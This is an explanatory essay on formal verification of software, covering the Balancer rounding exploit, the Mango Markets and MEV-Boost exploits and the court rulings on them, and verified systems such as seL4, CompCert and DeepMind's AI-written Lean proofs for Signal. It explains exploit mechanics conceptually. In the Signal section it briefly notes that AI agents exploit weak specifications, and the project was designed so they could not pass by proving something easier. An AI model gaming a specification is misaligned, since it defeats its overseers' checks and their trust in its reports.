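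Estimates of the total loss differ, partly because they cover different things. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) also cites an estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts the loss at $128.64 million, and Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* puts it at more than $100 million. Brener and colleagues estimate more than $120 million for Balancer and the exchanges that had copied its code. CertiK counts about $130 million for the same group, $113 million of it from Balancer, and reports that freezes and returns reduced the total to about $96.4 million. Balancer's own figures, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, are $121.1 million stolen and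 $45.7 million protected or recovered.

Nobody could have intervened during the attack, because a single transaction took about $63 million. Much of the recovery depended on powers outside the pools. For example, CertiK reports that the staking service StakeWise destroyed about $19 million of its own tokens held in the thief's accounts. Some Balancer pools could not be paused, which BlockSec says enabled many follow-up and copycat attacks.

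### The two missing properties

After the theft Certora named two further properties that it says would have caught the fault:

```
round trip:     swapping a token for another and back never returns more
                than the trader started with
share value:    no user operation lowers the value of one pool token
```

The pool with 100 units of each token shows why. Suppose that, because of rounding, a trader takes 99 units of y but pays only the 109.4 units of x due for 98. The pool now holds 209.4 units of x and 1 of y, and the formula gives a D of 190.3 instead of 200. A pool token is worth D divided by the number of pool tokens, which the swap has not changed, so each pool token has lost almost 5 percent of its value. A single swap has therefore broken the share-value property. If the trader then returns the 99 units of y, the contract holds D at 190.3 and pays out 119.1 units of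 x. That is nearly 10 more than the trader paid, so the round-trip property fails too.

The 2022 properties still hold, because nobody has minted anything. Even a rule requiring buyers to pay the full current price for new pool tokens would not have helped, because the rounding had already lowered that price.

### Whether better properties would have been enough

Certora concludes that solvency proofs are not sufficient. On this account the method worked and people chose the wrong things to prove.

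Much of the evidence supports this. Each missing property can be stated in one sentence without any detail of the attack, unlike some of the invariants that Bobadilla and colleagues wrote after other thefts. Certora says it routinely proves such rules for other exchanges and lending services. The danger was also well known. OpenZeppelin's *balancer contracts audit*, a review of an earlier version, had warned that rounding did not always favour the pool and that exploiting it might be profitable "under extreme conditions", but rated the problem as low severity. In October 2023 an attack on related Balancer pools used incorrect rounding to obtain tokens for free. Spearbit (2024) listed that attack in a review of Bex, a copy of Balancer that lost about $12 million in the 2025 theft.

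It is less clear whether a prover could have checked the missing properties. Certora admits that replacing the stable-pool arithmetic with simplified versions made proofs easier but can hide small rounding errors that build up. If the simplified version never rounds, a prover may confirm that it satisfies the round-trip property even though the real contract does not. Provers can also fail to reach an answer, and slides by Certora list "unknown" and "timeout" among the possible results.

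Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024) again claims correctness with respect to formal rules, this time for Balancer's version 3 and after close attention to rounding. Certora proved that swapping back and forth never gains funds, but only for a simplified model of a pool. The real vault, the contract that holds every pool's assets, remained too complex for the prover. For other calculations that were too complex to prove fully, Certora added tests. Certora acknowledges that the round-trip rule does not exclude every exploit.

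Version 3 also has a simpler design. It no longer has pools that trade their own tokens, it calculates everything to 18 decimal places, and it fixes the direction of rounding for each calculation. Certora and Trail of Bits both confirmed that version 3 does not have the 2025 fault, but that may be due more to the redesign than to the proof.

Certora's post does not report running the two new properties on the version 2 code. Doing so might well have exposed the fault, since a prover needs only one counterexample to show that a property fails, and finding one can be much easier than proving that the property always holds. But the method affects which properties a team chooses, because a team with a limited budget will tend to prove those its prover can handle.

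Certora also has a stake in the answer. It had worked with Balancer for four years, and after the theft it helped rescue about $4.1 million under an existing service relationship, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. The other auditors have reputations to protect. In October 2021 Trail of Bits had reported a rounding problem in related pools, but gave it "undetermined severity" because it could not tell whether anyone could profit from it. It now says the thief used the same vulnerability. The agreed scope of its September 2022 review of the composable pools left out the arithmetic library. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin's two audits of version 2 did not cover the faulty pools.

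The three firms agree that rounding was the cause, which makes Certora's technical explanation credible. Each firm proposes a remedy that resembles what it sells. Certora wants stronger properties, Trail of Bits emphasises *fuzzing* (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs), and OpenZeppelin recommends long-term contracts with auditors. To its credit, Certora does not blame the scope of its work, which included the contract that the thief drained.

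### Finding missing properties before an attack

A tool can produce the kind of deliberate cheat that Appel's students wrote by hand for the sorting program. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) does this with *mutation testing*, which makes a small change to a program and reruns the prover against the same specification. If the altered program, or mutant, passes, the specification has a gap.

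Ji's example is a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A mutant that also deletes the last item passes, because the specification, like the first one for sorting, does not constrain the length of the result.

Some gaps in a specification are deliberate. For instance, it may let programmers choose which sorting method to use. Ji therefore uses the program's ordinary tests to help identify accidental gaps. The mutant fails a test that [0, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], which suggests that somebody forgot the rule about length. If a mutant passes the tests too, a person has to decide whether the gap matters.

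The method found 13 blind spots in the specification of the Diem Payment Network, a set of payment contracts, and 21 in that of s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS encryption protocol. Dedicated specialists had written both specifications. The method cannot show that no gaps remain, and it can miss some when the prover relies on hints tied closely to the original code. For example, a changed loop may still meet the specification but fail verification because its old invariant no longer fits.

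If the two properties from 2022 had been Balancer's whole specification, mutation testing would very probably have shown that the specification was too weak. A mutant that halved the price of every swap would satisfy both properties, although any ordinary price test would reject it. The rounding fault is harder to expose, because a mutant that rounded in the other direction would probably pass any test with normal balances. Someone would then have had to decide whether the difference mattered, and the programmers had already decided that it didn't.

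Fuzzing can search for the small balances at which rounding errors matter. Trail of Bits, which makes fuzzing tools, considers fuzzing the most effective way to test such conditions, with proof as a complement. In its view, the common rule that rounding must favour the protocol is insufficient, because it does not cover everything that can happen over several operations. It recommends that teams write down how each calculation must round and give at least an informal argument for it. Ackee suggests comparing the contract's results with high-precision calculations of the same formula. The tester then doesn't have to think of every property, but somebody still has to choose inputs that include nearly empty pools.

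AI tools may also help. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes Heimdallr, a tool that was given the source code of contracts involved in 20 costly exploits after June 2025. It identified 17 of the flaws, including Balancer's. But every contract in the test had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the result gives little indication of how many false alarms an auditor would face with other contracts.

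### Making the specification binding

In *Specification is Law*, Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues propose that developers be able to create or change a contract only if its code meets a formal specification. Ethereum does not let developers edit a contract once it is in place, so those who expect to make changes often use a *proxy*, a contract that holds the assets and runs code from a second contract. Whoever controls the proxy can usually replace that code with any other by pointing the proxy at a different contract. Under the proposal, only a service called a "trusted deployer" can make this switch. It first runs a prover and rejects code that fails the specification, which stays fixed for the contract's lifetime.

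Antonino and colleagues tested the approach on 68 versions of contracts that follow three common Ethereum standards, and it flagged 20 as unsafe. Their prover also catches a reentrancy fault like the DAO's in a small example wallet. It uses a rule that a withdrawal must reduce the caller's balance by the amount withdrawn and leave all other balances unchanged.

At least one rejection is debatable. In one version of the code for Uniswap, another exchange, a spending allowance does not shrink in a special case involving the largest number the language can represent. The specification requires allowances to shrink, so Antonino and colleagues classify this as a programming error. But the programmers may have included the special case to allow unlimited spending.

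A deployer that checked only the two properties from 2022 would have approved Balancer's flawed pools. The older version of the code comment stated the condition under which the rounding was safe, but a later pool type broke that condition and no tool checked for it. If the deployer had also checked the condition as a formal rule, it would have rejected the new pools until somebody dealt with the rounding.

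A fixed specification also prevents anyone from adding a property to an existing contract after discovering that it is missing. Antonino and colleagues say developers should validate their specifications, but treat this as a separate problem. Their rules apply only to calls that finish successfully, so a contract that rejected every withdrawal would pass, and its users' money would be stuck.

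## Mango Markets and MEV-Boost: exploits that followed the code

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a thinly traded token called MNGO, then borrowed about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform for trading and lending cryptocurrency. The platform's contracts valued his collateral at the new price and lent him what their rules allowed. Unlike Balancer's contracts, they did not miscalculate a price.

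In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, obtained about $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum after software failed to check two fields. American prosecutors charged all three men with fraud. Ethereum's users had dealt with the DAO theft themselves by changing the ledger, but in these cases judges had to decide whether the law could prohibit conduct that the code allowed.

### How a price became a loan

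Mango Markets let people trade the MNGO perpetual, a contract that never expires and whose value follows the price of the MNGO token. A trader with a "long" position gains when the price rises, and one with a "short" position gains when it falls. Users could borrow against these positions without pledging anything outside the platform, according to *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite positions in them, in effect trading with himself. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which raised the value of his long position on Mango.

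Some invented round numbers show why this paid. Suppose MNGO costs 10 cents. A trader deposits $10 million in each of two accounts, and the first goes long on 100 million tokens while the second goes short on the same number. The contract lends up to 80 percent of an account's value. If p is the price in dollars, the first account's figures in millions of dollars are:

```
value         = 10 + 100 × (p − 0.10)
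largest loan  = 0.8 × value

p = 0.10:   value 10,    loan 8
p = 1.00:   value 100,   loan 80
```

At a price of $1, the first account has gained $90 million, but the second account owes that money and has only $10 million. Most of the first account's collateral is therefore a debt that the trader owes himself and will never pay. The contract checks each account separately, so it lends him $80 million of other people's deposits against the first. He then abandons both accounts. If pushing up the price cost $5 million, he has spent $25 million to get $80 million, a profit of $55 million.

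When Eisenberg sold his MNGO on the other exchanges, the price fell and his short position gained value, and he borrowed against that position too. WilmerHale describes the total he borrowed as effectively all the assets on the platform.

The price was real, in that people had traded at it. The designers' mistake was to assume that a lender could sell a large amount of a token at about its market price. That is roughly true of a heavily traded asset, but one determined buyer could make it false for MNGO within a day. The specification relied on this false assumption, so a proof that the code met the specification would not have exposed the problem.

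### Three defences and what they cost

A smart contract reads market prices from a source known as a *price oracle*. One defence is to have the oracle report an average over time instead of the latest price. Another is to cap the total that all users together may borrow against a token. A third is to refuse thinly traded tokens as collateral, including any gains on positions in them. With the same invented numbers, they work out as follows:

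| Rule | Value the contract counts | Largest loan | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest price, no limit | $100m | $80m | gains $55m |
| One-hour average, price held at $1 for six minutes | $19m | $15.2m | loses $9.8m |
| Cap of $6m on all loans against the token | $100m | $6m | loses $19m |
| Gains on thinly traded tokens do not count | $10m | $8m | loses $17m |

The 19-cent average in the second row comes from 54 minutes at 10 cents and six minutes at $1. Averaging makes manipulation more expensive but still possible. If the trader kept the price at $1 for ten minutes, the average would reach 25 cents and the loan would equal his $20 million in deposits. If he kept it there longer, the loan would exceed his deposits, and the excess would start to cover the cost of the manipulation. But all that time, everyone else who held MNGO could sell it to him at ten times the usual price.

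The delay can harm honest users. If the price really falls from 10 cents to 5, the average is still 9.5 cents six minutes later, so the contract would lend 7.6 cents against a token worth 5, and the lenders would bear the loss. The contract could instead use the lower of the average and the latest price. That protects lenders, but a brief dip, whether natural or engineered, could then force the sale of an honest borrower's collateral. Anyone whose tokens have genuinely risen in price must also wait before borrowing against the gain.

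A cap on borrowing limits the loss even if the manipulation succeeds. It has to apply to everyone's loans combined, since a trader can open more accounts. With a cap of $10 million, the trader in the example could deposit $2.5 million, spend the same $5 million on moving the price, and still make $2.5 million. Only a cap below about $6.7 million removes the profit. Honest borrowers share the same cap, and once total loans reach it, the contract rejects new ones even if the collateral is sound.

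The ban is the simplest rule to enforce, but it is the harshest on honest users because holders of small tokens can't borrow against them at all. Someone also has to define "thinly traded" and keep checking, because a token that traded heavily when the platform approved it may be thinly traded a year later.

Each of the three rules limits a quantity that the contract can measure, without requiring it to detect manipulation, which depends on a trader's purpose. The designers could have written any of them beforehand, since the attack on Harvest Finance two years earlier had shown the harm a distorted price could cause.

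Better price oracles would not stop every attack of this kind. In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026 in which someone manipulated a price or another economic quantity that a contract relied on, with losses totaling $524 million. In the February 2026 attack on the XDK token, the fault was in the token's own code. When somebody sold XDK into a trading pool, the code removed XDK from the pool without withdrawing a proportional amount of the other token. The attacker repeated this until XDK was scarce in the pool and therefore expensive, then sold. A better oracle would not have fixed the code that caused the abnormal price.

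Wu and colleagues also tested seven detection methods on their collection, and the best found 50.4 percent of the attacks. Many of the methods look for patterns from earlier attacks, and some raise false alarms because they cannot determine whether an outsider could control the suspicious quantity.

### How a relay released a block too early

One *validator*, a participant who has put up a deposit, has the right to propose the contents of each block of transactions on Ethereum. Before that, most transactions wait in a public queue. "Sandwich" bots watch the queue for large purchases. They buy just before a large purchase, which raises the price the ordinary buyer pays, and sell just after it. Profit from choosing or ordering transactions in this way is called *maximal extractable value*, or MEV.

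MEV-Boost is software that lets validators obtain ready-made blocks from others. The person who assembled a block doesn't want the validator to copy its profitable trades, so an intermediary called a *relay* hides the contents until the validator signs the block's header, a short summary of the block. Signing commits the validator to publishing the block unchanged.

BTC-ECHO, a German news site, describes how the brothers got around this. When their own validator was about to propose a block, they placed eight bait purchases in the public queue, and several bots prepared to sandwich them. A relay called Ultrasound offered the validator a block containing the bots' trades. The validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026). The relay didn't check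 those fields and released the block's contents anyway.

The brothers could now see the bots' trades. They built a second block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own bait purchases with sales of the same tokens. The bots' purchases raised the price, and the brothers sold to them at the higher price. Ethereum's network rejected the first block because its header was invalid, so it accepted the second, which was correctly signed. The bots were left with nearly worthless tokens.

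The relay needed to check that the header it got back matched the one it had offered. This check would not have affected honest validators, because they return the header unaltered. If the validator had signed a valid header, the relay could have published the first block itself, and the brothers' replacement would have had to compete with it. Unlike Mango's lending rule, this rule already existed in substance, since the relay's purpose was to withhold the block's contents until the validator had made a binding commitment, so the failure is closer to an implementation gap.

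Ethereum had a second safeguard, a penalty for signing two blocks for the same slot. The penalty excluded the brothers' validator and cost them about 1 ether, which was trivial compared with $25 million.

Relays have since tightened their checks, according to BTC-ECHO. Some traders now also hide their transactions from the bots by sending them directly to the people who assemble blocks, but they have to trust those few intermediaries.

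### Eisenberg's conviction and its reversal

Four days after the exploit, Eisenberg acknowledged it on Twitter, called it a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said the trades were legal. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department described the case as its first about open-market manipulation of cryptocurrency.

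In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, undid all three convictions, for two reasons. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, as Mondaq's *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned On Appeal* notes, and a Mango user and a technology supplier in New York were not enough to justify trying him there. The judge did find that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO. WilmerHale therefore thinks prosecutors could charge the manipulation in another district.

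The judge acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud, which requires a *material misrepresentation*, a false statement capable of influencing its recipient. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, and that no evidence showed users were obliged to repay. Mango had no terms of service. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, in a passage quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, and the button could as well have said "access collateral".

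Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief of 22 December 2025 they argued that borrowing means intending to repay. They also pointed to the instructions in Mango's user guide that borrowers pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan. The acquittal still appeared to stand in late November 2026, when the law firm Steptoe cited it as precedent without mentioning any decision on the appeal.

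### The brothers' mistrial and acquittal

The jury in the brothers' trial could not agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors wanted to retry them in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*. On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted them instead.

Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) sets out Clarke's reasoning. The brothers promised the bots nothing by placing the bait purchases, since a transaction in the public queue is not guaranteed a position in any particular block. The harder issue was the validator's signature on a header, which prosecutors said was a promise to publish a valid block. Clarke held that they had not proved this, because the signature might equally mean that the validator will either propose the block or accept the penalty, which the brothers paid.

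The zeros in the header were false, but the relay released the block's contents without checking them. Clarke therefore found that they had not influenced the relay's behaviour, which made them immaterial. The missing check thus helped the brothers in court as well as in the exploit.

Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's 'design,'" according to the news site Protos, but she did not accept that this amounted to fraud. She contrasted it with *spoofing*, in which traders place orders they mean to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud because it gives a false impression of supply or demand in a regulated market whose rules forbid it. Ethereum had no terms of use that bound the brothers, and the evidence at trial described how the software worked, not what its users had agreed to.

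Both judges decided that prosecutors had failed to prove a material misrepresentation, which is one element of fraud. The brothers' money-laundering charge depended on the fraud, so it failed too. Neither judge held that whatever code permits is lawful, and Clarke expressly left open whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed an uncharged crime. Other courts don't have to follow either decision, because both came from trial judges.

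### Whether the law should supply the missing intent

People who say "code is law" believe anyone may do whatever a contract's code allows. In a more cautious version of this view, participants have to follow only written rules, whether in code or in plain language. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief in the brothers' case against what it called the "honest validator" theory of fraud. According to Protos, its executive Peter Van Valkenburgh worried that the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators.

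The worry is reasonable because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison, and a designer can add a check or a written rule far more easily than a stranger can guess the designer's intent. The brothers' case also shows how hard it is to decide which intention should count. The bots were built to profit at the expense of ordinary buyers, who had not agreed to that either, so a standard of fairness strict enough to condemn the brothers might well condemn the bots' trading too.

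However, this view has trouble accounting for people outside the system. Eisenberg bought MNGO on three other exchanges and moved the price for everyone who traded it there. Those traders had not agreed to Mango's code, and WilmerHale points out that the court judged this conduct by its effect on the wider market. The view also leaves open which documents count as the rules. The prosecutors think Mango's user guide counted, but the judge found no binding rule about repayment.

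The opposite view is that law should fill in what the code left out. The prosecutors compare Mango's contracts to banks' loan-approval software. A bank whose software fails to check for some kind of deceit has not agreed to give its money away, and they see no reason to treat a lender on a blockchain differently. This argument seems persuasive for Mango, because "borrow" has an ordinary meaning that users and designers shared, and a court can rely on it without guessing at anyone's private wishes. The argument is weaker for MEV-Boost, because "sign a header" has no ordinary meaning and the participants expected one another to take any advantage they could.

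Leaving courts to consider intent after an exploit also makes the outcome hard to predict. One jury convicted, another couldn't agree on a verdict, and two judges found the evidence of fraud insufficient.

Written terms would narrow the disagreement. A platform could state that borrowers must repay and must not trade in order to move the price of their own collateral. The second requirement, unlike the three defences in code, refers directly to a trader's purpose. A court can infer that purpose from messages and trading records, but a smart contract cannot detect it. Steptoe thinks that binding terms might have brought the brothers' case closer to spoofing. Designers would still have to make the terms binding on people who use a smart contract directly without visiting the website where the terms appear.

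Even then a court can only act after the loss. Prosecutors note that people controlled Mango's software and paused it in response to Eisenberg, but by then he had borrowed almost everything on the platform.

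## Verified system software: seL4, CompCert and Signal's encryption library

Certora could prove some of Balancer's properties only for simplified versions of the arithmetic. Other teams have proved much more about the code that people run. The best-known examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a *compiler*, which translates programs into machine instructions. In November 2026, Google DeepMind verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, using proofs written by AI agents.

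### An operating-system kernel and a compiler

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can expose everything on the machine. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C do only what a formal specification allows. The proof implies that, under their stated assumptions, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

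The top-level specification defines what each request to the kernel should achieve but leaves some choices open. For example, when the kernel decides which program runs next, it may pick any program that is ready, or none. A kernel that always left the processor idle would satisfy this part of the specification, much as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. A second, more detailed specification defines the actual scheduling policy, and the team proved that the C code follows it too.

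The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which around nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. The team expected the proof of a second kernel to take only six, which is still nearly three times the 2.2 person-years spent designing and writing seL4. The last stage of the proof exposed 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and other checks had found only 16.

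seL4 has also held up against people who were trying to break it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe an unmanned helicopter on which seL4 separated the flight software from an ordinary Linux system. Professional attackers received full control of the Linux system and could crash it, but they could not get out of it to interfere with the flight.

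Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof and code. CompCert's main theorem is that if a source program has a well-defined meaning and the compiler produces an output, the output behaves as the source program prescribes. The designers did not need to know what any of the programs were for. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, but CompCert's developers wanted a working compiler and had no reason to build one that did this. The same is true of seL4, whose specification would allow the kernel to leave the processor idle. Loose specifications do little harm when the people writing the code share their purpose.

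### Where later tests found faults

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside unverified compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have one correct output. If a program prints different results when compiled with two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

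CompCert had bugs too, but they lay outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the program's text and was unverified at the time. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert sometimes supplied a number that was too large. The description's writers had left out the limit because they expected the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers, which it did. Csmith found no errors in CompCert's optimising stages, though it found errors in those stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could find no wrong output, after about six years of processor time.

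*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that each run across several computers. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct.

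Most of the 11 connecting-code bugs are environment gaps. For example, Chapar relied on the network to deliver each message only once, but real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a duplicate could make the system return inconsistent data. The bugs in the tools are more worrying because they can leave open an implementation gap that people believe is closed. For example, IronFleet's tools could count a crash of the prover as a successful proof.

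The trusted base is everything that could be wrong without making the proof fail, and an attacker who knows what it includes will start looking there. For seL4 in 2009, it included the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly. A team can shrink the trusted base by proving more of it correct. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from seL4's trusted base by proving that the machine code matched the C code. But some of it always remains, because a proof about a processor assumes that someone's description of that processor is accurate.

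### What DeepMind specified for Signal

Signal's encryption also protects messages in WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved properties of two parts of it. One is PQXDH, the handshake in which two people establish a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. The other is the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The four main properties, in plain words, are:

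```
handshake secrecy:         an eavesdropper cannot learn the shared secret
authentication:            each side is talking to the person it thinks it is
forward secrecy:           stealing today's keys does not reveal past messages
post-compromise security:  after a break-in ends, fresh keys make later
                           messages secret again
```

Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways, and the project used both. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the key, and considers every way an attacker could intercept, replay and recombine messages. A *computational* proof instead assumes that certain underlying problems are as hard as cryptographers think, and shows that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*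 (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer.

A proof about the protocol alone would not rule out mistakes in the code, so DeepMind's team worked on the *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the compiler produces. They wrote a small command-line program, linked it with Signal's library, compiled it for AArch64 (the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors) and proved the properties of the resulting binary. The team does not have to trust the compiler, because a compiler error that broke one of the properties would make the proof impossible, but it does have to trust a formal description of what each machine instruction does.

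The proofs are in *Lean*, a programming language and proof checker. A person or program writes each step of an argument in Lean, and a small piece of software called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The rest of Lean can help to find a proof, but for an ordinary proof only the kernel has to be right. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

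Users can easily enlarge this trusted base. One Lean command accepts the result of a compiled program without a kernel check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a deliberate experiment in which the program was compiled from an outdated version of its definition. Lean then accepted a proof of "False", from which any statement follows.

### How agents and people divided the work

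AlphaProof Code separates writing specifications from writing proofs. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal statements, and that human experts reviewed every statement. A team of agents then searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier. This matters because AI systems do exploit weak specifications when they can.

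The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. More than four fifths of the proof is therefore devoted to a step that protocol-level proofs leave out. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million" lines, so the count probably depends on what is included. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim that these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

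The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. That is 0.4 percent of the size of the proof, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel in C. Agents also audited the work and flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to review again. The low figure is plausible, because nobody needs to read a proof that the proof checker has verified. But the agents chose that 1 percent, so a reviewer who reads only what they flag will miss any problems they overlooked. The human review of every specification is the stronger protection.

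The project took four weeks, and the team had a head start. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH after its publication in 2023, then worked on a new ratchet from the start of its design. In April 2026, Signal and two other organisations had also launched a public project to verify the protocol and the whole app in Lean (Infobae, *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado*, 2026).

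### The test on known faults

The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it analysed. That could mean the code is sound, or that the specification was too weak to expose a fault. To help determine which, the team put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into test versions of the program. In both cases the system produced a proof, checked by Lean, that the faulty version broke one of the symbolic security theorems.

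This is better evidence than a failed proof would have been, since provers can also fail on correct programs. It works like the mutation testing Ji used on payment contracts, but with real mistakes instead of artificial ones. It shows that at least some of the security theorems rule something out, unlike the condition in Dafny's sorting tutorial, which every array satisfied. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a kind people already knew to look for.

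### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers conversations between two people but not the generation of keys. Every other property depends on those keys being unpredictable. In 2008 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, disclosed that a mistaken edit had limited their encryption software to 32,768 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A proof that assumed random keys would still have been valid, even though an attacker could have read the messages.

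The proof relies on assumptions about what the low-level cryptographic components do, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, a weaker source than the paper. The proof also does not cover the app around the library. Tom's Hardware points out that a proof of this sort probably would not catch code added to the app to copy messages before encryption. The "post-quantum" label does not apply to authentication, which still relies on a problem that a quantum computer could solve, according to Signal's description of PQXDH.

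An intruder who stays on the phone can also go on reading messages. Post-compromise security promises recovery only after the intruder has lost access.

### Why encryption is unusually easy to specify

Cryptographers have spent decades working out what it means for a message to be secret, and they usually define it as a game. A standard version runs as follows:

```
1. the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁
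2. the system picks b = 0 or 1 at random and encrypts m_b
3. the attacker sees the encrypted message and guesses b

secure if no attacker with feasible computing power guesses b
correctly with probability noticeably above 1/2
```

For forward secrecy, the attacker in the game also receives the device's keys at some point after step 2, and its guess must still be no better than chance.

This definition covers every feasible attacker who interacts with the system in the ways the game allows, including one who uses a method nobody has thought of, so it doesn't need to list attacks. It also defines the harm exactly, since learning anything useful about a message would help an attacker tell it from another. Mango Markets' designers had no comparable definition of sound collateral, and an accurate one would have had to include how other people trade. Buterin worried that a list of fairness claims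 would grow until it had bugs of its own, but that problem hardly arises for secrecy.

The definition still covers less than some users expect. It requires the two messages to be the same length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. Users who want to hide how much they write, or to whom, need a different property and a different proof. DeepMind's team also found that published definitions did not always fit a working program. Tom's Hardware quotes the team as saying that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature".

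### When proofs become cheap

Other projects besides Signal also suggest that the cost of proof is falling. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved CompCert into Lean in six weeks, although they had the original proof to follow. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software and prove properties of it, including several encryption protocols and a messaging client. The prover completed 49,280 separate proof tasks, and Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than for comparable work by hand. The fall in total cost is harder to judge, because Google would not tell reporters what the Signal project cost, and agents can use a great deal of computing in four weeks. The proofs are also still very long. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies a program that generates machine code as it runs, needed about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500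 lines of C.

If agents can do the hard proofs at low cost, a team can choose which properties to prove by how much they matter rather than by what its prover can handle. That would remove one of the pressures that weakened Balancer's specification. The team could also repeat the proof whenever the code changes. Nobody has yet shown that agents could do this for a system like Balancer within an ordinary budget.

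Someone must still choose which properties to prove, and Chaudhuri and colleagues found that this choice took up most of their effort. They write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Philipp's results are consistent with this. The agents proved full correctness only for selected components. For the rest, they proved the absence of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but a program can avoid every such error and still do the wrong thing. Tests with known answers, attempts to exchange messages with other software, and human review revealed some defects that the prover had missed. CyberScoop reports that Apple's engineers, working on the company's own encryption library, also could not verify everything formally and combined proof with conventional testing.

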